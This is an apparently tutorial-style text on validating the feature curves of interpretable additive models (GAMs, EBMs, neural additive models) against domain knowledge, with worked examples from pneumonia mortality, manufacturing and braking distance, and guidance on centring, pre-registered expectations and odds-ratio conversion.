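# Checking an Interpretable Additive Model's Feature Effects Against Domain Knowledge

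## What an additive model's curves show and what can be checked

An additive model is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each feature, which is a piece of information such as a patient's age. The model has one function for each feature, and each function can be plotted as a curve. *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions* (Wood, 2020) traces the general form to Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who introduced the generalized additive model, or GAM, in 1986. Researchers now fit such models to hospital deaths, credit scores, house prices and earthquake damage, often because an expert can check the curves one at a time against existing knowledge of the subject. To do so, the expert has to know how the curves combine into a prediction and what the height of a curve means.

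### The formula and one prediction

In its current form the model is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

E[y] is the expected value of the outcome y, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The intercept β₀ is a constant. Each f_j is a shape function, which takes the value of one feature and returns that feature's contribution as a number. Each f_ij is an interaction term, a function of two features together, which a heat map can display. The terms on the right add up to the score, and the link function g connects the score to the expected outcome. For a numerical outcome such as a house price, g usually leaves the value unchanged, so the score is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Ordinary logistic regression is the special case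 in which every shape function is a straight line.

A medical example makes this concrete. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each, to predict who would die. About one patient in ten did. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of −2.197, so that is the intercept. Take an 86-year-old with a fever above 41.5 °C and a very low diastolic blood pressure, and suppose that the patient's other features contribute nothing. The age curve stands at +0.35 at 86. A fever that high adds about a full point, and low diastolic pressure can add as much again. Then

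$$s = -2.197 + 0.35 + 1 + 1 = 0.153, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.153}} \approx 0.54$$

and the predicted chance of death is 54%. Change only the age to 40, where the curve stands at −0.27, and the score falls by 0.62, which brings the chance down to 39%. For a patient without the fever and the low pressure, the same 0.62 is the difference between 14% and 8%. Plots of shape functions therefore use log-odds, because on that scale the step from 40 to 86 has the same size for every patient.

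A given age adds the same amount to every patient's score unless an interaction term involves age. The pneumonia model has ten interaction terms, out of 1,035 possible pairs, and one of them joins age and cancer. That term is highest for the youngest cancer patients and declines with age. Its heat map and the age curve together show the whole effect of age.

Interaction terms are added to the sum like any other term. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, give a made-up example with an intercept of zero, two shape functions that return −0.36 and 0.13, and an interaction term that returns 0.25. The paper prints the total as −0.02 and the probability as 49.5%, but the terms add up to +0.02, which gives a probability of 50.5% and changes the predicted class. Readers can find such an error by hand, which is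 much of the appeal of this kind of model.

### Where the curves come from

The formula leaves open what sort of function each f_j is. Three methods are common, and they leave recognisable marks on the curves.

Splines are the oldest. A spline is a sum of fixed basis functions, typically small overlapping bumps, each multiplied by a coefficient, and fitting the curve means choosing the coefficients. With enough bumps and no restraint, the curve would run through every data point, noise included. The usual remedy, as Wood sets it out, is to subtract a penalty from the measure of fit:

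$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\int f''(x)^2\,dx$$

The second derivative f″ is the rate at which the slope changes, so the penalty is zero for a straight line and large for a wiggly curve. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between fit and smoothness, and software can choose it from the data, for instance by testing how well the curve predicts points left out of the fit. A sudden jump would require an enormous change of slope over a tiny distance, which would make the penalty very large, so the fitted curve rounds the jump off. With several features, the original procedure cycled through them, fitting a smooth curve for each one to whatever the other curves had left unexplained.

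The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds its curves from decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation under that name in *InterpretML*. Training starts from a constant, the log-odds of a positive case in the training data. The algorithm then fits a very small tree, using only one feature, to the errors that remain. It multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate (0.01 in Hsiao and colleagues' study) and adds the result to the model. The next tree does the same with the next feature. After the last feature the cycle begins again, for up to 5,000 rounds in that study, or until predictions on held-out data stop improving. Each step is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. At the end, the algorithm adds up each feature's trees to get that feature's shape function. It then looks for interactions by trying a tree on each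 pair of features. It keeps the pairs that most reduce the remaining error and trains them in the same cyclic way. The final curves are averages over several such models, each trained on a different subsample of the data, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes.

An EBM's curves have steps because they are sums of trees. A tree with one feature cuts that feature's range at a few thresholds and returns a constant for each piece; a tree with three leaves makes two cuts. Adding thousands of these trees still produces a curve made of steps, but the steps are smaller and there are many more of them. To make a prediction, the model looks up the step that the patient's value falls on in each curve.

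*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) proposed models that give each feature its own small neural network and train all the networks jointly. In practice, standard networks tend to produce smooth curves even when the data are jagged. The team built a toy dataset with one feature, 100 evenly spaced values and a random probability at each, so that a perfect fit had to be jagged. A standard network with 1,024 hidden units still produced a fairly smooth line after 10,000 training passes. They then designed a different hidden unit, the ExU, which learns its weights on a logarithmic scale so that a tiny change in input can produce a large change in output. Networks of ExUs followed the jumps far better. On a dataset of intensive-care patients, though, the two versions produced visibly different curves with about the same accuracy, and later work cited by Zhang, Martinelli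 and John (2025) in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* suggests that the standard units do better in practice.

So part of a curve's shape comes from the fitting method, though some jumps do seem to be real. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts an earlier finding that mortality jumps at around retirement age, a pattern that can disappear when curves are forced to be smooth. The pneumonia curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may reflect retirement and its effects on activity and insurance. They cannot rule out that the jump at 86, where the error bars are wider, is an artefact.

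### Why the height of a curve needs a convention

The formula has a loose end. Add 5 to the age curve everywhere, subtract 5 from the temperature curve, and every prediction stays exactly as it was. For any constant Δ,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \left(f_1(x_1) + \Delta\right) + \left(f_2(x_2) - \Delta\right)$$

The data constrain only the sum, so no amount of data can distinguish one version from the other. A curve's height has no meaning until someone chooses a convention for setting it.

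The curves are usually centred by subtracting each curve's average over the training data, so that its new average is zero, and adding the amount subtracted to the intercept. Hsiao and colleagues give an example of two models, one with an intercept of 5 and the other with an intercept of 8, one term lowered by 1 and another lowered by 2. The models make the same predictions, and centring gives them the same intercept and curves. The EBM centres its curves in this way, which makes its intercept the average score. This is close to the log-odds of the base rate but not quite equal to it, because the probability at the average score differs from the average probability.

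Under this convention, +0.35 at age 86 means 0.35 above age's average contribution among these patients. A hospital with an older population would get a lower number at 86 even if the biology were the same. Likewise, a negative value means a contribution below the average for these patients, which doesn't establish a protective effect.

Programs also centre curves differently. *Tail Halos* (2026) centres over the observed data, while *Laplace approximation for fast Bayesian inference in generalized additive models* (2020) centres over an evenly spaced grid along the feature's range. Suppose a curve is flat, steps up by 1 halfway along the axis, and is flat again, with only a tenth of the data above the step. The two levels are −0.1 and +0.9 if the curve is centred over the data, and −0.5 and +0.5 if it is centred over the grid, but they differ by 1 in both cases. The difference between a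 curve's values at two chosen feature values is called a contrast, and unlike the curve's height, it does not change when a constant is added to the curve.

Interaction terms cause a larger problem, because part of the effect of age can move from the age curve into the age-and-cancer term without changing the predictions. This can alter the curve's shape as well as its height. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a step in EBM training called purification, which corrects this by moving everything that depends on one feature alone back into that feature's curve. Neither centring nor purification helps with concurvity, where functions of other features can closely reproduce a function of the feature being examined.

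### Three questions about one curve

A person who calls the age curve "right" could mean that the plot shows what the model computes, that the model has caught the pattern in its training data, or that the pattern comes from what age does to the body. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Does the explanation match the model?
- Does the model match the data?
- Do the data match the mechanism in the world?

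*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was correct, and notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing explanations with human annotations. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. A judge who reads a sensible-sounding account of a reoffending score, and mistakes it for how the model reached the score, may be worse off than a judge with no account.

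That danger applies mainly to post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method estimates feature contributions after training. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour near a single prediction. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. Both only approximate the model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the approximation can be poor.

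An additive model's curves show its computation exactly, because the model makes a prediction by adding up the values on them. Agarwal and colleagues call their plots an "exact description" of how the model arrives at a prediction. This holds only if the reader also counts the interaction terms, and the description is of little use if the features themselves are unintelligible. Exact curves can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the functions EBMs learn can be so irregular, with sharp local fluctuations, that a practitioner cannot check them against domain knowledge at all.

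Because an additive model's curves describe the model exactly, an absurd curve can't be blamed on a bad explanation, and the cause must lie in the model or the data. Transparency doesn't prevent absurd curves. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, observe that a glass-box form does not by itself bring domain knowledge into a model, and *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an expert may be unable to justify the explanations of an accurate and transparent EBM.

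*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) calls the match between model and data "data fidelity", meaning how far one can trust a model to reflect true patterns in the data. It can fail unnoticed where data are thin. The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve is flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute, but the records contain no heart rates in that range because normal readings had been entered as zero. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reports splines with pronounced structure in regions that contain no data. The simplest protection is to plot the number of cases at each value under the curve.

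Whether the data match the mechanism is the hardest of the three questions to settle. The intensive-care dataset that Chang and colleagues examined includes the P/F ratio, a measure of how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Clinicians often skip this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at 332. The plot matches the model, and the model matches the data. It matches them better than a spline, which cannot drop so sharply and is distorted from 300 to 600 as a result. But the drop comes from how the missing values were filled in, not from any change in lung function at 332.

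Settling such matters requires knowledge from outside the dataset, and sometimes that knowledge supports the model. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) fitted additive and other transparent models to DNA sequences to find what distinguishes the sites where the enzyme that transcribes genes tends to pause. The additive model, given no description of the task, picked out the base guanine just upstream of the pause. A separate experiment on one gene supported this result. Inserting a guanine-free stretch near the gene's start abolished the pausing, and turning the stretch around, which put guanine back into the transcript, restored it.

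How much a mismatch with the mechanism matters depends on how the model is used. The pneumonia model scores both asthma and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it a good model for a health insurer but thinks it needs repair before anybody uses it to decide on treatment.

The age curve of that model shows why the curves are worth checking. It is low and flat up to 50, rises slowly and then steeply to 90, and levels off, much as a doctor would expect. Above 100 it drops, so the model assigns a lower risk to a 103-year-old than to a 95-year-old who is otherwise identical. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, since very few patients were 95 or older and the error bars there are wide enough to allow a flat line. The project aimed to decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat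 at home, so the drop could lead to a centenarian being sent home. The model ranked patients by risk better than the four other models in the comparison, but the data included so few people of that age that the drop could hardly have affected that result.

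## Stating the expectation before looking at the curve

A doctor who sees the pneumonia model's risk fall after age 100 can easily explain the drop by saying that people who live that long are unusually robust. If the curve had kept rising, the same doctor could have attributed the rise to frailty. Because the doctor could explain either curve, having an explanation is no evidence that the model is right. The remedy is to write down an expectation before anybody sees the curve, stating the direction, shape or size the effect should have. The expectation must be specific enough for some curves to contradict it, and "age matters" is too vague because almost any curve would fit it.

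### From a direction to a number

The weakest useful expectation is that the effect is higher at one named feature value than at another, such as a higher risk of death at age 80 than at 50. For a shape function f of age, this means f(80) − f(50) > 0, with no constraint on the curve at other ages.

Monotonicity extends the claim to every pair of values in a range, so that f(b) ≥ f(a) whenever b > a. The pneumonia model's age curve has the right direction from 50 to 80 but isn't monotonic, because it drops above 100. In *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models*, Poursanidis, Link and colleagues (2024) give three monotonic expectations for press hardening, in which a factory heats sheet metal, presses it and cools it quickly. The metal should be harder when the furnace is hotter or the cooling time is longer, and softer when the move from furnace to press takes longer.

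A convex curve's slope never decreases from left to right, so a falling convex curve drops steeply and then levels off. In *Capturing and incorporating expert knowledge into machine learning models for quality prediction*, Link, Poursanidis and colleagues (2022) report that an expert expected roughness to fall this way when a rotating brush smooths a metal part, with the first seconds of brushing removing more roughness than the last.

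For smooth curves, the usual formulas are f′(x) ≥ 0 for a rising curve and f″(x) ≥ 0 for a convex one. They are useless for an EBM, because a program that checked derivatives on the flat parts of the steps would pass every EBM curve ever fitted. For step functions it is better to compare values at evenly spaced points a < b < c, far enough apart to span several steps. The curve is convex at that resolution if

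$$f(c) - f(b) \ge f(b) - f(a)$$

Many medical measurements have a healthy middle range. Blood potassium is normally between about 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L, and levels far outside that range on either side can disturb the heart's rhythm. A reviewer could expect the lowest risk to fall inside the range, with higher risk at both 2.5 and 6.5. Such a curve need not be convex, since it may flatten at the extremes. Link and colleagues also use a "rebound" condition, which limits how far a curve may climb again after falling. If the feature runs from a to b and the curve's lowest value is m, the condition is

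$$f(b) - m \le r\,(f(a) - m)$$

With r = 1/2, a curve that falls by 0.10 from its left end may climb back by at most 0.05 at its right end.

Bounds give the highest and lowest acceptable values. The brushing expert put roughness between 0.1 and 0.5 micrometres. That range applies to the model's whole prediction and can't be transferred to one curve, because a curve's height depends on how the program centres it. The equivalent for a single curve is a cap on the difference in height between any two points on it. For example, a cap of 3 in log-odds means no change in that feature alone may multiply the odds by more than about 20.

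A threshold expectation is a prediction of where a curve should jump. Most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65, so the age curve in a model that predicts whether somebody has insurance should jump there. The expectation needs a window, say 64 to 66, and a minimum height for the jump, or a steady slope would pass.

Sometimes existing knowledge supplies a number. A car that brakes from speed v, on a road where the tyres have friction μ, travels a distance d before it stops:

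$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}, \qquad \log d = 2\log v - \log \mu - \log 2g$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The right-hand version is an additive model for log d. Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h adds 2 log 2, or about 1.39, which means four times the distance. Wet tyres grip less at high speed, so on wet roads a reviewer might accept anything from 3.5 to 6 times, a contrast of 1.25 to 1.79. The width of the interval matters as much as its centre, because a wide enough interval will accept any curve.

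"No effect" is stricter still, since it requires a flat curve over the whole range. Fitted curves always wobble a little, so this expectation needs a margin, such as a difference of at most 0.05 between the highest and lowest points. Murder or theft figures in a model of wind damage are a good candidate. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, mentions this example, and the regulators want the insurer to explain why the model includes those figures.

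### What each kind of source supports

People usually trust physical law most, followed by randomised trials, pooled observational studies, guidelines and, last, one expert's opinion. This ranking is based on how well each source establishes the mechanism in the world, which may differ from what a particular dataset will show.

Physical law can support any of these forms, including an exact size, as long as the feature measures the quantity in the law. The braking formula uses friction, but a dataset is more likely to include road temperature, which is only a proxy for it.

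A randomised trial supports an expected sign and interval for a feature's effect in the people and at the doses it tested. The RECOVERY trial found in 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among Covid-19 patients on ventilators, but had no benefit for patients who were not receiving oxygen. An additive model with a single dexamethasone term and no interaction with ventilation could not match both results. Even a model that accurately describes hospital records could show dexamethasone raising the risk of death if doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients.

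Pooled observational studies are closer to an additive model, because they also estimate associations after adjusting for other factors. They can support an expectation about the curve's shape across a wide range of values. The expected interval for the effect's size should be wider than the published one, because the studies will have adjusted for different factors than the model. They can also share the model's errors, because the same confounding may affect both.

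Guidelines are a good source for which features matter and in which direction. Their thresholds are less useful for predicting the curve's shape, because they are set for deciding when to act, and risk need not change there. In 2017, American cardiology societies lowered their definition of high blood pressure from a systolic reading of 140 to 130. Large pooled studies find that deaths from stroke and heart disease rise steadily from about 115, so there is no reason to expect a step at 130 or 140. Recorded risk might even dip just above the threshold, where treatment begins. A step is a reasonable expectation when the outcome is itself the decision, such as whether a doctor prescribes a drug.

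One expert's opinion usually supports an expectation about the curve's direction and perhaps its rough shape. If the curve contradicts that opinion, the expert may be wrong. It helps to ask two experts separately and drop any expectation they disagree on.

### Turning an expert's sketches into constraints

Link and colleagues developed a procedure for collecting this kind of knowledge from process experts in factories. For the brushing process, they had 125 roughness measurements at various combinations of five settings. They first fitted an ordinary polynomial to the data and showed graphs of it to an expert. The curve for one setting can change with the other four, so there are infinitely many possible graphs. The team therefore chose two combinations of settings, one close to the data and one far from it. At each combination, they graphed the polynomial against one setting at a time, holding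 the other four fixed. An additive model without interaction terms needs only one curve per feature, which makes this step much easier.

The expert noted where the graphs confirmed or contradicted expectations, and the team drew simple sketches of the expected shapes. The team then translated the sketches into inequalities like those above and fitted a new polynomial that had to satisfy them everywhere. If the expert still saw something wrong, they repeated the process.

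In the brushing case, the expert noticed roughness predictions well below what brushing can achieve, and a curve for the workpiece's rotation speed that bent the wrong way. The final list of expectations covered all five settings. Roughness should fall with cutting time and level off, be convex in cutting depth, be convex with a limited rebound in the two rotation speeds, and rise with the diameter of the abrasive grit.

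The expectation about grit shows why the record should include units. The dataset gives grit diameter as a mesh size, from 400 to 800, and by the usual convention a higher mesh number means finer grit. If roughness rises with diameter, it falls with mesh number, so a reviewer who read the column as a diameter would expect the curve to slope the wrong way.

This is a sensible way to build a model from little data, but it has a serious weakness as a test of a model because the expert sees the model first. The expert may never object to a curve that is wrong but plausible, and the process always ends in agreement because the cycle continues until the expert is satisfied.

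The milling example from Poursanidis and colleagues illustrates the problem. They predicted cutting force and surface roughness for three aluminium alloys, with 80 measurements for each alloy and outcome. One feature was the friction coefficient of the tool's coating, and the expert supplied expected shapes for it. The refitted model still looked wrong along that feature. The team rechecked the data, found that they conflicted with the expected shapes, and dropped those shapes because a single coefficient does not fully capture how the coating behaves. That may well be true, but if the data had happened to agree, probably nobody would have questioned the coefficient, and the expectation would have looked confirmed.

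The press-hardening example comes closer to a real test. Its three expectations came from an earlier study, so they were already fixed when Poursanidis and colleagues ran software that automatically searches for an accurate model. Every model the software produced in cross-validation violated all three, although the average test error of these models was slightly lower than that of the models that met the expectations. Any violation counted, however small, and the team notes that in one of the brushing models the violations covered only very small regions. An expectation should therefore also include how large a reversal has to be before it matters.

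### What supervisors ask for

Insurance and bank supervisors already ask for part of this. The NAIC guide to generalized linear models, the regressions behind most American car and home insurance prices, suggests that regulators obtain a "rational explanation" of why an increase in each predictor should raise or lower the predicted losses or costs. The explanation should go beyond correlation, but "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If the insurer has no explanation, the regulator may examine the variable more closely. The NAIC puts this item at the third of four levels of importance, for reviews in which earlier answers have left concerns unresolved. Under a more routine item, at level two, regulators ask how each rating variable relates to the risk of loss, and the model's results should be consistent with the expected direction.

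*The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, argues that the draft had no legal basis for telling regulators to require that every rating factor be causal or intuitive. The adopted text describes itself as guidance that cannot change legal standards. It leaves for later any fuller advice on how regulators should seek a causal or rational explanation of a variable's direction.

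EU law requires the risk estimates that European banks use to set their capital to be "plausible and intuitive". In *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), the European Banking Authority (EBA) recommends that banks analyse how each risk driver relates to the model's output with everything else held equal, then assess whether that relationship makes economic sense. When a non-financial variable matters, the EBA expects the bank to work out what it means in financial terms, and suggests checking whether a financial variable would work equally well.

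None of these items covers whether the insurer wrote the explanation before seeing the result. An insurer can fit the model, read off the signs and then write a rationale for each one, and reviewers tend to find reasons for whatever they see. The NAIC recognises a related problem in the choice of variables. If a company tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001, the evidence is far weaker than if it had tested only that one. Among 1,000 variables with no effect, about one should reach 0.001 by chance.

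### Writing the expectations down

Blank axes labelled with the feature's name, its unit and the range of the data can give experts much of the help with remembering that they would get from seeing the model's graphs first. The expert draws the expected curve on the axes, and somebody dates and files the drawing before opening the model's curves. Anything the expert thinks of afterwards goes on a separate list, which can guide repairs but doesn't count as a test.

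Each expectation also has to allow for the other features in the model. More bedrooms usually mean a more expensive house, but in a model that already includes floor area, an extra bedroom means smaller rooms, and the curve may reasonably fall. In the NAIC's numerical example, a characteristic multiplies expected cost by 1.5 when considered alone and by 1.25 in the full model, which is a plausible refinement. If the figures are instead 0.7 and 1.25, the effect has changed direction, and a regulator may ask whether the characteristic is negatively correlated with other causes of loss.

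For some features the right entry is "no expectation", which, unlike "no effect", is consistent with any curve. It suits features that could plausibly work in either direction, and crude stand-ins such as the milling tool's friction coefficient. If a reviewer instead guesses the direction of 20 such features at random, about ten curves will contradict the guesses and prompt pointless investigations, while the other ten will seem to confirm them.

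The table below lists expectations for an imaginary additive model of braking distance on wet, unsalted roads. The model predicts the logarithm of the distance, so a contrast of 0.69 means the distance doubles. The margins are illustrative.

| Feature and range | Expectation | What would contradict it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 30 to 120 km/h | Braking from 100 km/h takes 3.5 to 6 times the distance of braking from 50 | A contrast outside 1.25 to 1.79 | Physical law, widened for wet roads |
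| Road temperature, −15 to 35 °C | Distance at least doubles where the water freezes | f(−3) − f(3) below 0.69 | Physical law for the location, road tests for the size |
| Tread depth, 1 to 9 mm | Distance never rises as tread gets deeper, and there is no step at the EU legal minimum of 1.6 mm | A rise of more than 0.05 anywhere, or a jump of more than 0.1 between 1.5 and 1.7 mm | Tyre tests |
| Last digit of the number plate | No effect | Highest and lowest values more than 0.05 apart | No conceivable mechanism |
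| Vehicle mass, 800 to 3,000 kg | No expectation | Nothing | Conflicting considerations |

The curve for mass could slope either way, although a physicist might write "no effect" because mass does not appear in the braking formula. Heavier cars tend to have wider tyres and larger brakes, but a tyre's grip grows slightly less than in proportion to the load on it.

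## Putting the learned effect and the reference value on the same scale

The braking-distance expectations needed no conversion, because the formula and the model both described the logarithm of the distance. Published medical findings are rarely on the same scale as a model's curve. A study might report that the odds of dying rise by 30% with each decade of age, while the model's curve is at +0.29 at age 82. The first number is a ratio over ten years and the second is a height above an average, so they can't be compared directly.

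### From two heights to an odds ratio

The comparison has to start from a contrast, f(b) − f(a). For a yes-or-no outcome the heights are in log-odds, and the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds at } b}{\text{odds at } a} = e^{f(b)-f(a)}$$

Odds are p/(1−p), where p is the risk, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The formula holds for any patient, as long as only this feature changes and no interaction term involves it.

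*LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) includes part of the age curve from an additive model of pneumonia deaths. The curve is 0.216 between ages 77.5 and 80.5, and 0.290 between 81.5 and 85.5. The difference in log-odds is 0.074, and e^0.074 is about 1.08, so the older patients have about 8% higher odds of death than otherwise identical younger ones. The curve is −0.467 for the youngest patients, up to age 50.5, and 0.503 for the oldest, from age 88.5. That difference is 0.970, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.6. The error bars around two values on the curve do not give the margin of error for the difference between them.

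Next, the intervals have to match. A published odds ratio of 1.30 per decade normally comes from a model with a straight line for age, so it implies 1.30², or 1.69, over twenty years. Converting a step curve to a figure per decade is riskier because the result depends on which ages are chosen. Ages 80 and 82 fall on the two steps above, and so do 78 and 85. Both pairs have a contrast of 0.074, but scaled to a decade the first gives an odds ratio of 1.45 and the second gives 1.11. The choice matters much less when the ages span nearly the whole curve. Ages 50 and 90 give 1.27 per decade, and ages 45 and 95 give 1.21. It is therefore safer to choose two ages far apart and convert the published value to that interval.

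The units may also differ. American laboratories report blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while European ones usually report urea in millimoles per litre. A urea level of 1 mmol/L corresponds to a BUN of about 2.8 mg/dL, so an odds ratio of 1.10 per mmol/L is 1.10^(1/2.8), or about 1.035, per mg/dL. A reviewer who compared a model's effect per mg/dL with the unconverted 1.10 would think the model had learned only about a third of the expected effect. To convert an odds ratio reported per standard deviation, the reviewer needs the standard deviation among the study's patients, which may differ from the one in the training data. If the study compared people over 65 with people under 65, the reviewer should average the curve over the patients in each group and subtract one average from the other.

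Many studies report a risk ratio, which divides one probability by another. For a patient whose risk at the starting value is p₀,

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{odds ratio}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times \text{odds ratio}}$$

An odds ratio of 9 corresponds to a risk ratio of 5 for someone whose starting risk is 10%, but only 1.8 for someone whose starting risk is 50%. When the starting risk is one in a thousand, the two ratios are nearly equal.

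Even a figure that a study labels "odds ratio" may be something else. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who have a disease with a sample of controls, and the meaning of the result depends on how they chose the controls. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary population of 40,000 in which 22.5% fall ill over ten years. Controls drawn from the people who are still healthy at the end give 2.43, the true odds ratio. Controls drawn from everybody present at the start give 2.00, the risk ratio. If the researchers draw controls in proportion to the time each person spent at risk, which Pearce describes as the norm today, they get 2.18, the ratio of the rates at which people fall ill. Researchers would report all three results as odds ratios, so the reviewer has to check the methods section before comparing a result with the model's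 curve.

### Turning one contribution into a probability

It is tempting to skip the contrast and convert a curve's height directly into a risk. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues gave the age curve in text form to GPT-4, a language model, and asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. GPT-4 took the height at 82, put it through the logistic formula and answered 57.2%:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.29}} \approx 0.572$$

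This answer is wrong, although the paper calls it correct. The 0.29 is only one term in the sum, and the paper's formula for the model also has an intercept and a term for every other feature. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that they add up to zero. Under that assumption, a patient whose age neither raised nor lowered the risk would have a 50% chance of dying.

A baseline of one death in ten, as in the worked example from Caruana and colleagues, gives a more realistic figure. An 82-year-old whose other contributions cancel out then has a score of −2.197 + 0.29 = −1.907 and a risk of 12.9%. This is still not quite the average risk at 82. To get that, one would compute the full score of every 82-year-old in the data, convert each score into a probability and average the probabilities.

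GPT-4 made the same mistake when asked how much risk rises over five years. It first calculated the contrast of 0.074 correctly, then converted the two heights to percentages separately and reported a rise from 53.8% to 57.2%. The paper calls this factually correct but incomplete. The first percentage is wrong even by GPT-4's own method, since 0.216 converts to 55.4%. With the baseline of one in ten, the risk rises from 12.1% to 12.9%, which is 0.8 percentage points rather than the 3.4 GPT-4 reported.

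Reporting the contrast itself avoids the ambiguity of a change in probability, which is hard to compare with anything unless the starting risk is also given. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on editing additive models, describes a jump in another pneumonia age curve as a 4.89% increase in the likelihood of dying between ages 86 and 87. If that means percentage points, the contrast is 0.20 for a patient who starts at 50% and 0.45 for one who starts at 10%. If it means a relative increase, the contrast for the patient at 10% is only 0.05.

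### Why the odds ratio can change without confounding

Suppose that a large randomised trial finds an odds ratio of 5.4 for some exposure, and the model's contrast corresponds to an odds ratio of 9. These can be the same effect. Imagine two groups of patients, equal in size, with half of each group exposed:

| | Risk if unexposed | Risk if exposed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 |
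| Higher-risk group | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Everybody | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The exposed and the unexposed contain the same mix of the two groups, so there is no confounding. The exposure raises the risk by 0.4 both in each group and overall, but the overall odds ratio is well below 9, the odds ratio in each group. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. An additive model that includes the group as a feature would learn a contrast of 2.20 for the exposure, which is the logarithm of 9. Without the group, it would learn 1.69.

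The cause is the curved relationship between log-odds and probability. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an example in which a treatment multiplies everybody's odds by 10, and a second factor, unrelated to the treatment, shifts people's log-odds anywhere from −10 to 10. Treatment raises the chance of the outcome from 4.7% to 33.2% for a person whose second factor is −3. But most people are so close to 0% or 100% that multiplying their odds by 10 hardly changes their probability. The odds ratio calculated from the average probabilities is therefore only about 1.6.

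Without confounding or interactions, the overall ratio is never further from 1 than the ratio with the other factors held fixed. Adding more predictors of the outcome moves the second ratio further from 1, and Daniel and colleagues point out that it can become arbitrarily large. An additive model with 46 features should therefore tend to have larger contrasts than a study that adjusted only for age and sex. A reviewer who ignores this may wrongly conclude that the model's effects are too large.

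How much this matters depends on how common the outcome is. If the unexposed risks in the table were 0.1% and 0.5% instead of 10% and 50%, an odds ratio of 9 in each group would give an overall odds ratio of 8.9. Pearce considers the problem trivial for rare diseases and small in most practical settings. In the imaginary population above, where more than a fifth of people fall ill, adjusting for sex changes the odds ratio only from 2.43 to 2.50. The exceptions are outcomes that are common in at least some subgroups. Pneumonia death may be one, since the feverish 86-year-old in the first example had a predicted risk of 54%.

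Confounding can change the odds ratio further. Keep the risks in the table, but suppose that 80% of the higher-risk group and only 20% of the lower-risk group are exposed. The average risk is now 0.82 among the exposed and 0.18 among the unexposed, so an unadjusted comparison, which ignores group, gives an odds ratio of about 21. An analysis that adjusts for group can give either 9, the odds ratio with group held fixed, or 5.4, the odds ratio if everybody were exposed compared with nobody. Daniel and colleagues therefore want researchers to call the 9 "conditional" and the 5.4 "marginal", and to stop using "adjusted" as a synonym for "conditional".

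They also describe a simple way, which they credit to Zhang, to get the marginal value from a fitted model. You set the feature to b for every person in the data, leave their other features unchanged, and average the predicted probabilities. You repeat this with the feature set to a, then convert both averages to odds and divide the odds at b by the odds at a. In the example, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, which give an odds ratio of 5.4 even when the exposure is unevenly distributed.

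Calculating a marginal ratio from an additive model takes a few lines of code, but the result depends on the mix of patients. The same model gives a different ratio in a hospital whose patients are sicker than those in the published study. The calculation may also require predictions for implausible patients, such as a 95-year-old whose other features all describe a healthy 20-year-old. If the published study adjusted for only a few factors, it is often simpler to refit the additive model, adjusting for the same factors, and take the contrast from the refitted model.

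### Total and direct effects

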